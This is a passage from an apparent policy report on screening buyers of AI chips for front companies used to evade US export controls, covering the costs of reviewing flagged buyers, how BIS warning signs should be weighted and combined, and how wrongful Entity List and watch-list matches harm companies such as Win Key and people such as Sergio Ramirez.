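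For an exporter, M depends partly on the fine. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS. Suppose a buyer orders $2.5 million of servers, the exporter would make $250,000 in profit, and a diverted order has a 5 per cent chance of bringing the maximum fine of $5 million. Then M and W are both $250,000. If a review takes ten hours at $100 an hour, the exporter should review any buyer with more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being a front. A buyer that the first screen does not flag has about a 0.2 per cent chance (40 fronts among 19,542 buyers), so the exporter should review only flagged buyers. If the screen finds only 4 per cent of the fronts, an unflagged buyer has about a 0.5 per cent chance, and the exporter should review every order of that size.

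For a $25,000 order, at the same 5 per cent chance, the expected fine is about $18,700 and the lost profit from a wrongful refusal is $2,500. A ten-hour review is now worthwhile only if the probability that the customer is a front is between about 5 and 60 per cent. The exporter should therefore review a flag that is right 13 per cent of the time and ignore one that is right 1 per cent of the time.

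These sums count only the exporter's own losses. Most of the damage from a diverted server falls on other people, so an exporter that minimises its own costs will review too little. Peters asked Congress for higher fines for a similar reason, and compared the $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million that the law on arms exports allows for each violation. The difference matters mainly for small chip orders, because above $600,000, or about two GPU servers, the existing limit of twice the order's value already exceeds $1.2 million. Raising the chance of being caught from 5 to 10 per cent would double the expected fine on an order of any size.

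The law also limits how far an exporter can base its decisions on cost. Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter may generally rely on what a buyer tells it unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag". The exporter must then inquire, and if the answers don't explain the red flag, it should refuse the order or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application. An exporter that raises its program's threshold to avoid seeing flags takes a legal risk, because BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor.

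A bank should choose differently because it has far more customers and knows less about each one. If a bank ran the first screen on a million business customers, including all 100 fronts, it would flag about 20,000 companies, 60 of them correctly. At $1,000 a review, it would spend about $334,000 for each front it found. Screening only the 20,000 customers that buy AI servers would reduce that to about $7,600. Narrowing the population helps the bank much more than adjusting the threshold.

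BIS has recommended something similar to banks for Russia. It advises them to compare their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, with lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods there since 2023, according to trade records, and then look for red flags among the matches. Banks would find it harder to compile such a list for AI chips because tariff codes don't separate GPU servers from other computers.

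A prosecutor has to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, and a wrongful charge can ruin the accused even if a jury acquits, so a screening score should never be enough to bring charges. If prosecutors charged everyone with a 95 per cent probability of guilt, one defendant in 20 would be innocent. Criminal penalties also require a wilful violation, as Grunewald and Fist point out, and a link between two companies is weak evidence of what their owners intended. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, though it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Investigators deciding whether to request a bank record can act on much weaker evidence, because the record may clear the company.

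### Evidence beyond names

The fastest way to raise the share of correct flags is to add evidence that doesn't depend on names. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists the eleven warning signs for chip sellers, covers several kinds. It advises sellers to be wary if the buyer has little or no online presence, if its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, or if the declared end user is a law office or a virtual office. Another sign is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers.

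The same guidance asks sellers to check when a new customer was founded, whether its line of business fits the order, and who owns it. It also asks them to request a copy of the customer's business licence and a written statement from the data centre. BIS recommends confirming the statement through a visit or an independent auditor.

BIS also wants extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more of capacity for these servers. The 2024 order of 2,400 H100s through Malaysia would not have reached that threshold on its own, because those chips fill about 300 servers, which draw roughly 3 megawatts before cooling.

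Hao Global had almost no assets when it agreed to buy $10.8 million worth of boards, and two shipping companies allegedly paid for Earthmade's servers. Neither the chip guidance nor the standing list includes orders too large for the buyer's assets or payments by third parties, though both signs stand out in the prosecutions. The standing list's closest entries are a customer with little business background and one that offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. A seller can see which account a payment came from and, if the local register publishes the buyer's capital, compare it with the order.

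Each warning sign multiplies the odds that a company is a front by the share of fronts that show the sign divided by the share of honest buyers that show it. BIS gives no such figures for its warning signs, and the ones below are invented.

| Sign | Fronts that show it | Honest buyers that show it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded after October 2022 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Order more than ten times its capital | 50% | 5% | 10 |
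| Little or no web presence | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Named data centre can't house the servers | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| An unrelated company pays | 30% | 2% | 15 |

A sign that many honest buyers share barely raises the odds that a company is a front. Two of the eleven signs in the chip guidance are that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and that it received some before then but many more afterwards. Almost every company that joined the AI boom shows one or the other. If 98 per cent of fronts and 90 per cent of honest buyers do, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.09.

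A reassuring answer should lower the odds that a buyer is a front, but often not by much. With the figures in the table, finding that the buyer's data centre can house the servers multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.97, or about 0.41. Seeing the building does not rule out a front, because the Malaysian broker rented space in a real data centre to reassure sellers.

### Signs that occur together

As with the fields of a record, multiplying these factors is valid only if the signs are independent, and some of the BIS signs are not. A company founded in 2023 can't have received chips before October 2022, so counting both its age and its lack of earlier purchases counts one fact twice. A home address, a bare website and a virtual office also tend to go together, because all three are normal for a very small company.

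If the first three signs in the table were independent, 12 of the 100 fronts would show all three (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), and so would about 20 of the 19,900 honest buyers (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1). A buyer with all three would then have a 38 per cent chance of being a front.

Suppose many honest young resellers have little capital and no proper website, so that 300 honest buyers show all three signs. The signs cluster among fronts too, and 30 fronts show all three. A buyer with all three signs then has a 30 in 330, or 9 per cent, chance of being a front. The program that assumed the signs were independent overstated this chance by a factor of four, and the error was most unfair to small new businesses.

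The last two signs in the table depend less on the buyer's size, so they separate those 330 companies better. If they are independent of the other signs and of each other, 18 of the 30 fronts and nine of the 300 honest resellers name a data centre that can't house the servers, and the probability that a company naming one is a front rises to 67 per cent. If an unrelated company also pays for the order, the probability rises to about 97 per cent. Some dependence is likely, though, because an honest reseller with little capital may have a leasing company pay for its order.

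Only five or six of the 100 fronts would show all five signs, so a rule requiring all five would miss about 95 of them. A weighted score can flag a buyer on two strong signs and disregard three weak ones. An analyst can avoid the worst double counting by treating signs of smallness as a single sign. Measuring how often the combination occurs is better still. An exporter can do that for honest buyers by counting among customers it has known for years, but few people can do it for fronts because so few have been confirmed.

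### Who checks the flags

The American agency responsible for investigating flagged companies has few people to do it. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported only two Mandarin speakers on the agency's own staff as of May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what those officers can investigate inside China.

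BIS has grown since. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). In July 2026, Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a figure that may include staff other than export control officers (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
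| Budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 12 export control officers | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told Congress that his officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2027 budget request includes 290 more agents but only 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. That split makes sense if BIS is short of people to follow up leads. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to say how many people would be enough.

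The invented screen shows how much accurate flags matter when officers can check few buyers. Suppose six officers can each visit 60 companies a year, and only a fifth of the visits go to chip buyers because BIS controls many other goods. The officers can then check 72 flagged buyers a year. If 13 per cent of those buyers are fronts, they find about nine. Quadrupling the number of officers would raise that to about 38. With six officers, cutting the false-flag rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent would raise it to about 43. Both figures assume that a visit reveals whether a buyer is a front, which is optimistic given the alleged warehouse of dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

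Officers should also consider how many chips each buyer has ordered. A buyer of 1,000 chips with a 10 per cent chance of diverting them accounts for 100 diverted chips on average, while a buyer of 50 chips with a 60 per cent chance accounts for 30. If the two are otherwise alike, officers should visit the larger buyer first, even though it is less likely to be diverting chips.

The Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officers conduct post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). Those exports are openly declared, which makes them easier to follow than servers that a Malaysian company bought for somebody else.

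Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined the end-use checks meant to catch diversion to Russia and Belarus. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose which high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on possible violations. Poor records would also undermine any attempt to measure a screening program's accuracy, because the results of past checks are the closest thing BIS has to a list of which flags were right and wrong.

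The State Department's checks on arms exports are a rough comparison. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An unfavourable result does not necessarily mean diversion, and arms buyers differ from server buyers. Still, a chip screen would be doing remarkably well if 60 per cent of the companies it flagged were fronts.

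New data tools can make the queue longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described a plan to use one, the Commerce Screening System, to increase the licence applications that BIS screens each year from about 800 to about 40,000. At a 2 per cent false-flag rate, false flags would rise from about 16 to about 800. The wider coverage could still be worthwhile, especially now that BIS requires licences for chip sales to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Fronts there must now apply under their own names or find a way around the requirement. H.R. 4920, a bill in Congress, would go further, replacing the agency's main computer systems and adding commercial data and supply-chain tools, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

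False flags from companies' own systems add to the number of reports to review. Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that tracking features in chips would produce many false positives, wasting industry's time and BIS's, since BIS would have to investigate each report. He preferred more money for BIS, better due diligence and closer monitoring of end users. His objection is weaker if BIS ranks the reports instead of investigating every one, but ranking them requires the same evidence about buyers.

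Money and software may not be the only limits on enforcement. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce Department officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. If they are right, better flags would have made little difference in those cases.

Fines are a poor measure of how well BIS finds fronts. Peters reported that enforcement brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal year 2025, more than twice its budget. Large manufacturers such as Applied Materials, which settled for $252 million in 2026, can pay large fines, but a shell like Hao Global has almost no money. An agency that judged itself by the fines it collected would therefore neglect the companies that diversion depends on.

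### Estimating the fronts that nobody flagged

Checking flags reveals how many are right, but estimating how many fronts a screen misses takes other methods.

**Checking unflagged buyers at random.** The first screen flags 458 buyers and leaves 19,542, of which 40 are fronts. An investigator who checked 500 of the unflagged buyers at random would expect to find one front and would have a 36 per cent chance of finding none. If the sample contained none, the investigator could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.6 per cent of unflagged buyers, or about 117 companies, were fronts, so the screen might be finding as few as a third of all fronts. The investigator would have to check almost 4,900 buyers to expect to find ten fronts.

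The method assumes that checking a front always reveals it as one. If checks miss half of the fronts examined, the estimate is half the true number. Checking a larger share of buyers in risky groups, such as new resellers in Malaysia, gives a better estimate for the same work, as long as every buyer has some chance of selection and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.

An analyst can invent front companies, insert them into the data and count how many the program flags, much as bank regulators test sanctions screening with made-up customers. If it flags 60 of 100, its true detection rate on such records is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The test takes little work, and the analyst knows for certain which of the planted records are fronts. Somebody also has to keep a list of the invented companies so that nobody sends an officer to visit one.

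The planted fronts have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows how closely they do. Suppose the program finds 48 of 50 planted companies with altered spellings and two of 50 with entirely new names, which is half of the test set. If nine in ten real fronts use new names and the rest use altered spellings, it would find only about 13 per cent of them. The analyst should therefore report a separate result for each kind of front instead of an average. The people who write the planted records should not know how the program works, or they may write ones that it happens to find.

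Investigators could estimate the total number of fronts from two separate lists of confirmed ones, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. One list might come from the screen and the other from informants, if Congress created the paid whistleblower programme that Grunewald and Fist propose. Suppose the screen has found 60 fronts, informants have reported 30, and 18 companies are on both lists. The screen found 18 of the informants' 30, or 60 per cent. If it finds the same share of all fronts, there are 60/0.6, or 100, in total. Chance alone would leave a range of roughly 75 to 120.

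This works only if being on one list does not make a company more or less likely to be on the other. Careless fronts tend to show up in both the computer screen and informants' reports. Suppose 50 of the 100 fronts are careless and 50 careful. The screen finds 45 careless and 15 careful ones, and informants report 25 careless and five careful ones. The lists are still 60 and 30 companies long, but the expected overlap is now 24, and the estimate falls to 75. The estimate also leaves out any front that neither method could find.

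Two methods that look in different places can make the estimated total far too high. For example, informants inside American companies and a screen of Malaysian importers might turn up almost none of the same names. Taking both lists from the same newspaper reports would make the estimate too low.

Counting the overlap also depends on entity resolution. An informant may report "Aumist" while the screen has flagged Qiulan Computing, and an analyst who doesn't know they are the same company will count two fronts. Missing two of the 18 shared companies this way would raise the estimate from 100 to about 113. Wrongly linking two different companies called Qiulan would lower it.

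## What a false link does to a company, and how it is corrected

Most false flags lead to some questions and a delay for an honest company. A few lead to the loss of its bank account or suppliers, and it may never learn why. Some of the best-documented cases come from the Entity List. In May 2025 Reuters published a review of almost 100 Chinese and Hong Kong companies that BIS had added to the list in 2023 and 2024. The review found wrong or outdated details in 26 of the entries, according to The Standard's *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors outdated details*, which carried it.

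### What Reuters found at the listed addresses

Reporters visited at least one BIS-published address for 92 of the companies. Some of the addresses housed small service businesses, including a massage parlour and a beauty salon. Another, in Shenzhen, was an overgrown plot whose factory had been gone for years. About half of the places they visited were offices of secretarial firms. Staff at nine of these firms said the listed companies were no longer clients.

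A company can deserve its listing even if its address is wrong, so the 26 faulty entries don't mean that a quarter of the companies were innocent. Some of the details were probably right when BIS published them. Russian customs records show that 20 of the 92 companies exported restricted items worth $7.5 million to Russia in December 2023. Reuters checked only that month, the latest with complete data, so it would have missed companies that shipped only in other months. Most of these cases concerned Russia, not AI chips, but chip sellers screen customers against the same list.

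Doris Au has sold door locks and other hardware in Hong Kong for 25 years through Win Key (China-Hong Kong) Limited. In October 2023 BIS listed a company called Win Key, also known as Win Key Ltd and Win Key Limited, for supporting Russia's military industry. The entry gave two addresses, one belonging to a secretarial firm and the other to Au's warehouse. In June 2024 the Singapore bank DBS wrote to Au that it would close her business account, which it later froze. Au says that American and other foreign suppliers and couriers have also refused to ship to her, and she puts her losses at more than $600,000.

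BIS seems to have been right about Win Key Ltd. Customs data show that it sent $147 million of goods to Russia in 2023, including $104 million of restricted items such as chips. None of them came from Au's warehouse. A search that confused the two similar names could have put her address in the entry, but BIS did not answer Reuters' questions about errors, so the cause is unknown. The bank's reasons are uncertain too. Its letter mentioned activity or information that did not fit her account profile, but it did not mention the Entity List. Au found the entry herself by searching online.

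Crystal Ng's beauty salon did not have a name similar to a listed company's. She moved into an office in late 2023 and applied for accounts at HSBC and Dah Sing Bank. Both rejected her, and one told her that her address was on the Entity List. The previous tenant had been a secretarial firm. Ng moved the salon, and Dah Sing then gave her an account.

Denis Makkaveev, who runs a Hong Kong freight company that BIS listed in 2023, found it easier to carry on than Au did. He told Reuters that he got around the listing by registering two new companies, which took less than a week, and by taking payments through e-commerce platforms when banks avoided him. He says he only forwards goods and does not trade in military ones. A company with a warehouse, a known name and suppliers built up over 25 years can't replace itself in a week, so a listing can hurt an innocent company more than the one BIS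 meant to target.

### How one error spreads

BIS publishes the Entity List, and software companies load each change into the programs that exporters and banks use to check customers. Thomson Reuters told customers in *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* that its trade-compliance product already included one set of additions. Benjamin Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer and former US official, told Reuters that many banks automatically screen thousands of names a day, and that in his experience they are often "over-compliant". An address in one entry can therefore raise alerts at many banks and suppliers that have never dealt with each other.

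Correcting the entry will stop new alerts at firms that update their software, but it won't reverse decisions already made because of the old alerts. A bank has no routine reason to reopen an account it closed a year ago, and a note such as "possible sanctions link" stays in a customer's file until somebody deletes it. The customer may also have to tell its next bank that the last one closed its account, which looks bad even though the link was false.

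Arrow, an American electronics distributor with $28 billion in sales in 2024, had an error corrected unusually fast. On 8 October 2025 BIS added 29 entries for companies and addresses it linked to supplies for Iran, including Arrow China Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), according to International Trade Insights. Two days later SemiMedia's *U.S. adds Arrow subsidiaries to Entity List* (2025) reported that both were Arrow subsidiaries. Arrow's own spokesman had said the same about the Hong Kong company, but he later said that it was not affiliated with Arrow, Freifeld reports. The name seems to have misled Arrow even though it had full access to its own ownership records.

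BIS removed Arrow China on 10 November, together with six aliases in the Hong Kong company's entry. Federal Register (2025) explains that BIS had received information about how the aliases were related to Arrow China. This suggests that the original entry had combined names from two unconnected businesses. The removal also rested on promises to improve export compliance, so it was not simply an admission of error.

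According to NewsX, BIS lifted the restrictions by letter before it formally removed Arrow China from the list, so for a time the company could lawfully receive goods while any program that read the published list would still have flagged it. The Hong Kong company remains on the list under Arrow's name, so real Arrow companies can still trigger alerts for a near match. The correction also didn't change the news report, which a program that collects articles about companies could file under Arrow for years.

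The more databases copy an error, the more likely it is that at least one will keep it after the correction. If ten databases have copied it, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of dropping it within a year of the correction, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one still has it at the end of that year.

Copies can also look like independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst finds a company on an American list, on another government's list and in a vendor's file of risky firms, and multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by ten for each. If one company in 1,000 is guilty, the probability rises to 50 per cent. If the second and third merely copied the first, it should be only 1 per cent. Taiwan put Win Key Ltd on its own blacklist in October 2024, five months after the company had dissolved. Taiwan's economy ministry would not discuss the case, so an outsider can't tell whether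 Taiwan had evidence of its own.

### Alerts based on names alone

The best-documented false links are those described in a lawsuit against TransUnion, an American credit-reporting company. From 2002 it sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. According to *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017), the program compared only first and last names, ignoring dates and places of birth and social security numbers. For its ordinary credit reports, TransUnion did require further details, such as an address or date of birth, before attaching a debt to a person.

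In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer told him he could not get credit because he was on a "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). Experian and DealerTrack had also screened him that February and correctly reported that he was not on the list. TransUnion, whose alert had flagged him, could not name a single case in which the alert had correctly identified someone on the list.

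TransUnion had also been warned. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld a jury award over the same product in a case brought by a woman named Cortez. The judges in the Ramirez appeal wrote that the earlier ruling had given TransUnion much of the guidance it needed, National Law Review reports.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters over six months in 2011. The number of people with false alerts was probably higher, since the group included only those who had received the letters. A jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), which brought the total to about $40 million.

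In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of the group could not sue in federal court. Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the majority assumed TransUnion had been careless. It held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses had suffered a concrete harm, but that the other 6,332 had not, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts during those six months. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer never sends, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it was obviously harmful to receive a letter from a credit company calling you a potential terrorist.

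The justices disagreed partly about whether a risk of harm counts. In six months, TransUnion sent out the reports of about 23 per cent of the group. If everyone had the same chance of this in every half-year, about 79 per cent would have had a report sent within three years. The true figure would be lower, because some people apply for credit repeatedly and others never do. But the longer a false alert stays in a database, the more likely it is to reach somebody, and the majority's test covered only those six months.

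After the ruling, TransUnion agreed to pay $9 million instead of $40 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement won final approval in December 2022. The $9 million would come to about $1,100 a person if shared equally before legal costs.

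Wrongly linked companies usually have weaker protection than Ramirez did. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "maximum possible accuracy" in reports about consumers. The Act does not cover reports about companies, so a business like Au's could not use it against a trade data vendor.

### Asking BIS to remove or correct an entry

A listed company can ask BIS to remove or change its entry, under a procedure that dates from 2008. It has to write in English, give its reasons and attach evidence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) give 30 days for the review by a committee of several government departments. The 30 days begin when the committee receives the request, after a BIS review that has no stated time limit. The committee can also postpone its vote if all its members agree. The restrictions stay in force throughout the process.

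BIS explains that adding a company to the list takes a majority of the committee, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. If four departments voted and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of voting yes, a proposal to add a company would pass 31 per cent of the time and a proposal to remove one 6 per cent. Real departments discuss cases and influence each other, so the gap may be smaller, but one doubtful department can still block the correction of a warehouse address. A department that loses the vote can take the matter as high as the President, but the listed company has no appeal within BIS.

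Few companies ask for a change. BIS expects 20 requests a year for the Entity List and a smaller list of buyers it could not verify, at an average of 15 hours' work each (Federal Register, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Three years earlier, it expected five requests of three hours each (Federal Register, 2023). Even 20 is less than one for every 100 of the Entity List's more than 3,400 entries. The small number doesn't show that errors are rare, because many listed companies have little hope of success and others no longer exist. Win Key Ltd, for example, has been dissolved, so nobody there is likely to ask BIS to delete Au's warehouse from its entry.

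BIS's estimates don't cover the results of requests, so they give no success rate. BIS (2016) removed five companies in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates at their own request. The same rule added aliases and addresses to two Chinese entries, so a correction can also widen an entry. Steve Coonen, a former US official, compared the list to the Hotel California, which guests can never leave. Two other former officials told Reuters that the authorities tend to treat appeals with scepticism.

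Arrow China came off the list 33 days after BIS added it. Au emailed BIS and got a reply in December 2024 asking for more information. She sent it, and had heard nothing more when Reuters published its review about five months later. Arrow is a multinational that could document its own corporate structure and offer better compliance, while Au was asking about an entry that was not hers. The committee's written procedure covers listed companies asking about their own entries, but not a neighbour or a company with a similar name.

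The Treasury's procedure for its own sanctions list is more open in that a listed party can ask for a list of the unclassified sources behind the decision, according to OFAC's *Reconsideration Request Form*. Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* also mentions a Treasury hotline for mistaken identity and the option of a challenge in federal court. A list of sources would help a company like Au's more than a general right to object, because it could show where the wrong address came from.

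### Complaining to a bank or a data vendor

TransUnion reviewed the file of everyone who disputed an alert and removed the alert each time. In Ramirez's case, a handwritten note asking to "get me off the ofac list" was enough. But TransUnion sold the alerts for about nine years before it told consumers anything about them, and even then it did not mention in its letter that they could dispute the match. Most people who needed this easy manual review didn't know to ask for it.

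A bank customer faces the same difficulty. DBS gave Au little explanation, so she could not know which record to dispute. Ng learned the reason, but she got her account by moving premises rather than by persuading a bank that its alert was wrong. Nobody has published figures on how often banks reverse such decisions or how long they take.

Banks can also refuse more customers than the export rules require. BIS tells them that the rules don't in themselves forbid a wire transfer involving a listed company if the transfer is unconnected to an unlawful deal. DBS could therefore have kept even Win Key Ltd as a customer for lawful business. Knowingly financing an illegal export would have broken the rules, though, and the fear of a large fine makes small accounts unattractive.

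Suppose, with invented figures, that an account earns the bank $500 a year, a review costs $1,000 and a missed front would cost $1 million. Closing the account is cheaper than reviewing it, even if the bank is certain the customer is honest. Keeping it without a review is cheaper than closing it only if the chance that the customer is a front is below about 0.05 per cent. If the bank also had to bear a loss like Au's $600,000 when it closed an honest customer's account, a review would be the cheapest choice whenever that chance was between 0.1 and 99.8 per cent. The bank closes the account because the customer bears nearly all the cost of a mistaken closure.

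### Who should bear the doubt

BIS resolves much of the doubt against the buyer. To list a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or might well do so. BIS also tells sellers to treat a buyer's address as a match for a listed one unless they can confidently rule that out. This makes sense for "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor", which are plainly the same place. In a tower with hundreds of small offices, the same rule can also link unrelated tenants.

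A higher standard of proof would give front companies more time to ship restricted goods. Win Key Ltd shipped $104 million of them in 2023, or about $285,000 a day. At that rate, another $8.5 million of goods might have reached Russia if BIS had given the company 30 days' notice and a hearing. The notice would also have warned the company to move its business elsewhere, and Makkaveev did that in less than a week. The same reasoning applies to AI servers, which nobody outside China can easily recover after they cross the border.

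Critics answer that this speed harms people who did nothing except share a name, a building or a country with a suspect. Kavanaugh himself wrote that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the Treasury's list. The problem is worse for Chinese names written in Latin letters, the form most sellers see. Kostrzewa described some Hong Kong addresses as "haunted by ghosts of sanctioned entities past".

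A list places a heavy burden on a few honest companies and none on most, while a licence requirement for a whole country spreads the burden across many. BIS (2026) says it issued the November rule, which covers most chip buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, to stop Chinese customers from getting around export limits through foreign data centres. If one in 200 buyers is a front, as in the invented population of 20,000, then 199 honest companies must apply for every front that does. But the requirement accuses no particular company, so it leaves no false record for banks to copy.

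The two sides are partly arguing about different stages, since the case for speed is about how much evidence BIS needs before it restricts a company, and Au's complaint is about how long an error can last afterwards. BIS could have listed Win Key Ltd just as quickly and still deleted the warehouse within days of learning that it belonged to a company with a different registration number. Correcting the address would not have let any chips through, but it would have taken staff. Five former officials told Reuters that short staffing was one reason BIS struggles to assess mistaken identity and update entries.

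The evidence required should therefore increase with the consequences. A weak match can justify holding one shipment for a day while somebody checks a company number. Closing an account or publishing a name should require evidence that identifies the company itself. Once a company produces an official document that contradicts the match, the organisation that made the link should have to defend or withdraw it.

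### Limiting the harm

A confidence label helps only if the reader can see what it is based on. The alerts on TransUnion's credit reports described people only as a "potential match", and the car dealer still told Ramirez that he was on a terrorist list. A more useful alert about Au's company would have read: "Similar name and same address as an Entity List entry; company number not checked." A bank clerk reading that would know to look up the company number, whereas a bare score of 87 out of 100 would not show what to check.

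Every link should also include its source, such as the Entity List entry and its date, so that the database's maintainers can recheck the link when the entry changes. A vendor that records which customers received a link can send them the correction too. Recording the source also keeps analysts from double counting copies, since they can see when three warnings all come from one entry.

A person should make any decision that could do serious damage, and should see more evidence than the program used. A reviewer who saw only the two names would probably have confirmed TransUnion's mistake, but one who also saw the dates of birth could have cleared most people in seconds. For companies, the reviewer can check registration numbers instead. Win Key Ltd and Win Key (China-Hong Kong) Limited are separate registered companies, so their numbers differ however similar their names are. The reviewer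 must also be able to overrule the program without giving more justification than a refusal would need, or refusing will always be easier.

A company can correct a false link only if it knows about the error. A bank or supplier can normally tell a customer which list entry caused the problem and ask for its registration certificate. Investigators sometimes can't warn the company, because a warning would let a real front move its goods or money, and banks in many countries are not allowed to reveal that they have reported a customer to the authorities. Even then, a bank can ask every customer with the same kind of alert for a certificate, which gives honest companies a chance to clear themselves and tells a front very little.

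Links based on an address or a telephone number should expire unless somebody confirms them. If a quarter of a secretarial firm's clients leave each year, only about 56 per cent will still be there after two years, and an alert based on the address alone will increasingly flag new tenants like Ng. The expiry should apply to the link between the company and the address, not to the listing; otherwise a listed company could wait for its restrictions to lapse. A link based on a registration number can last much longer because nobody else will inherit the number.
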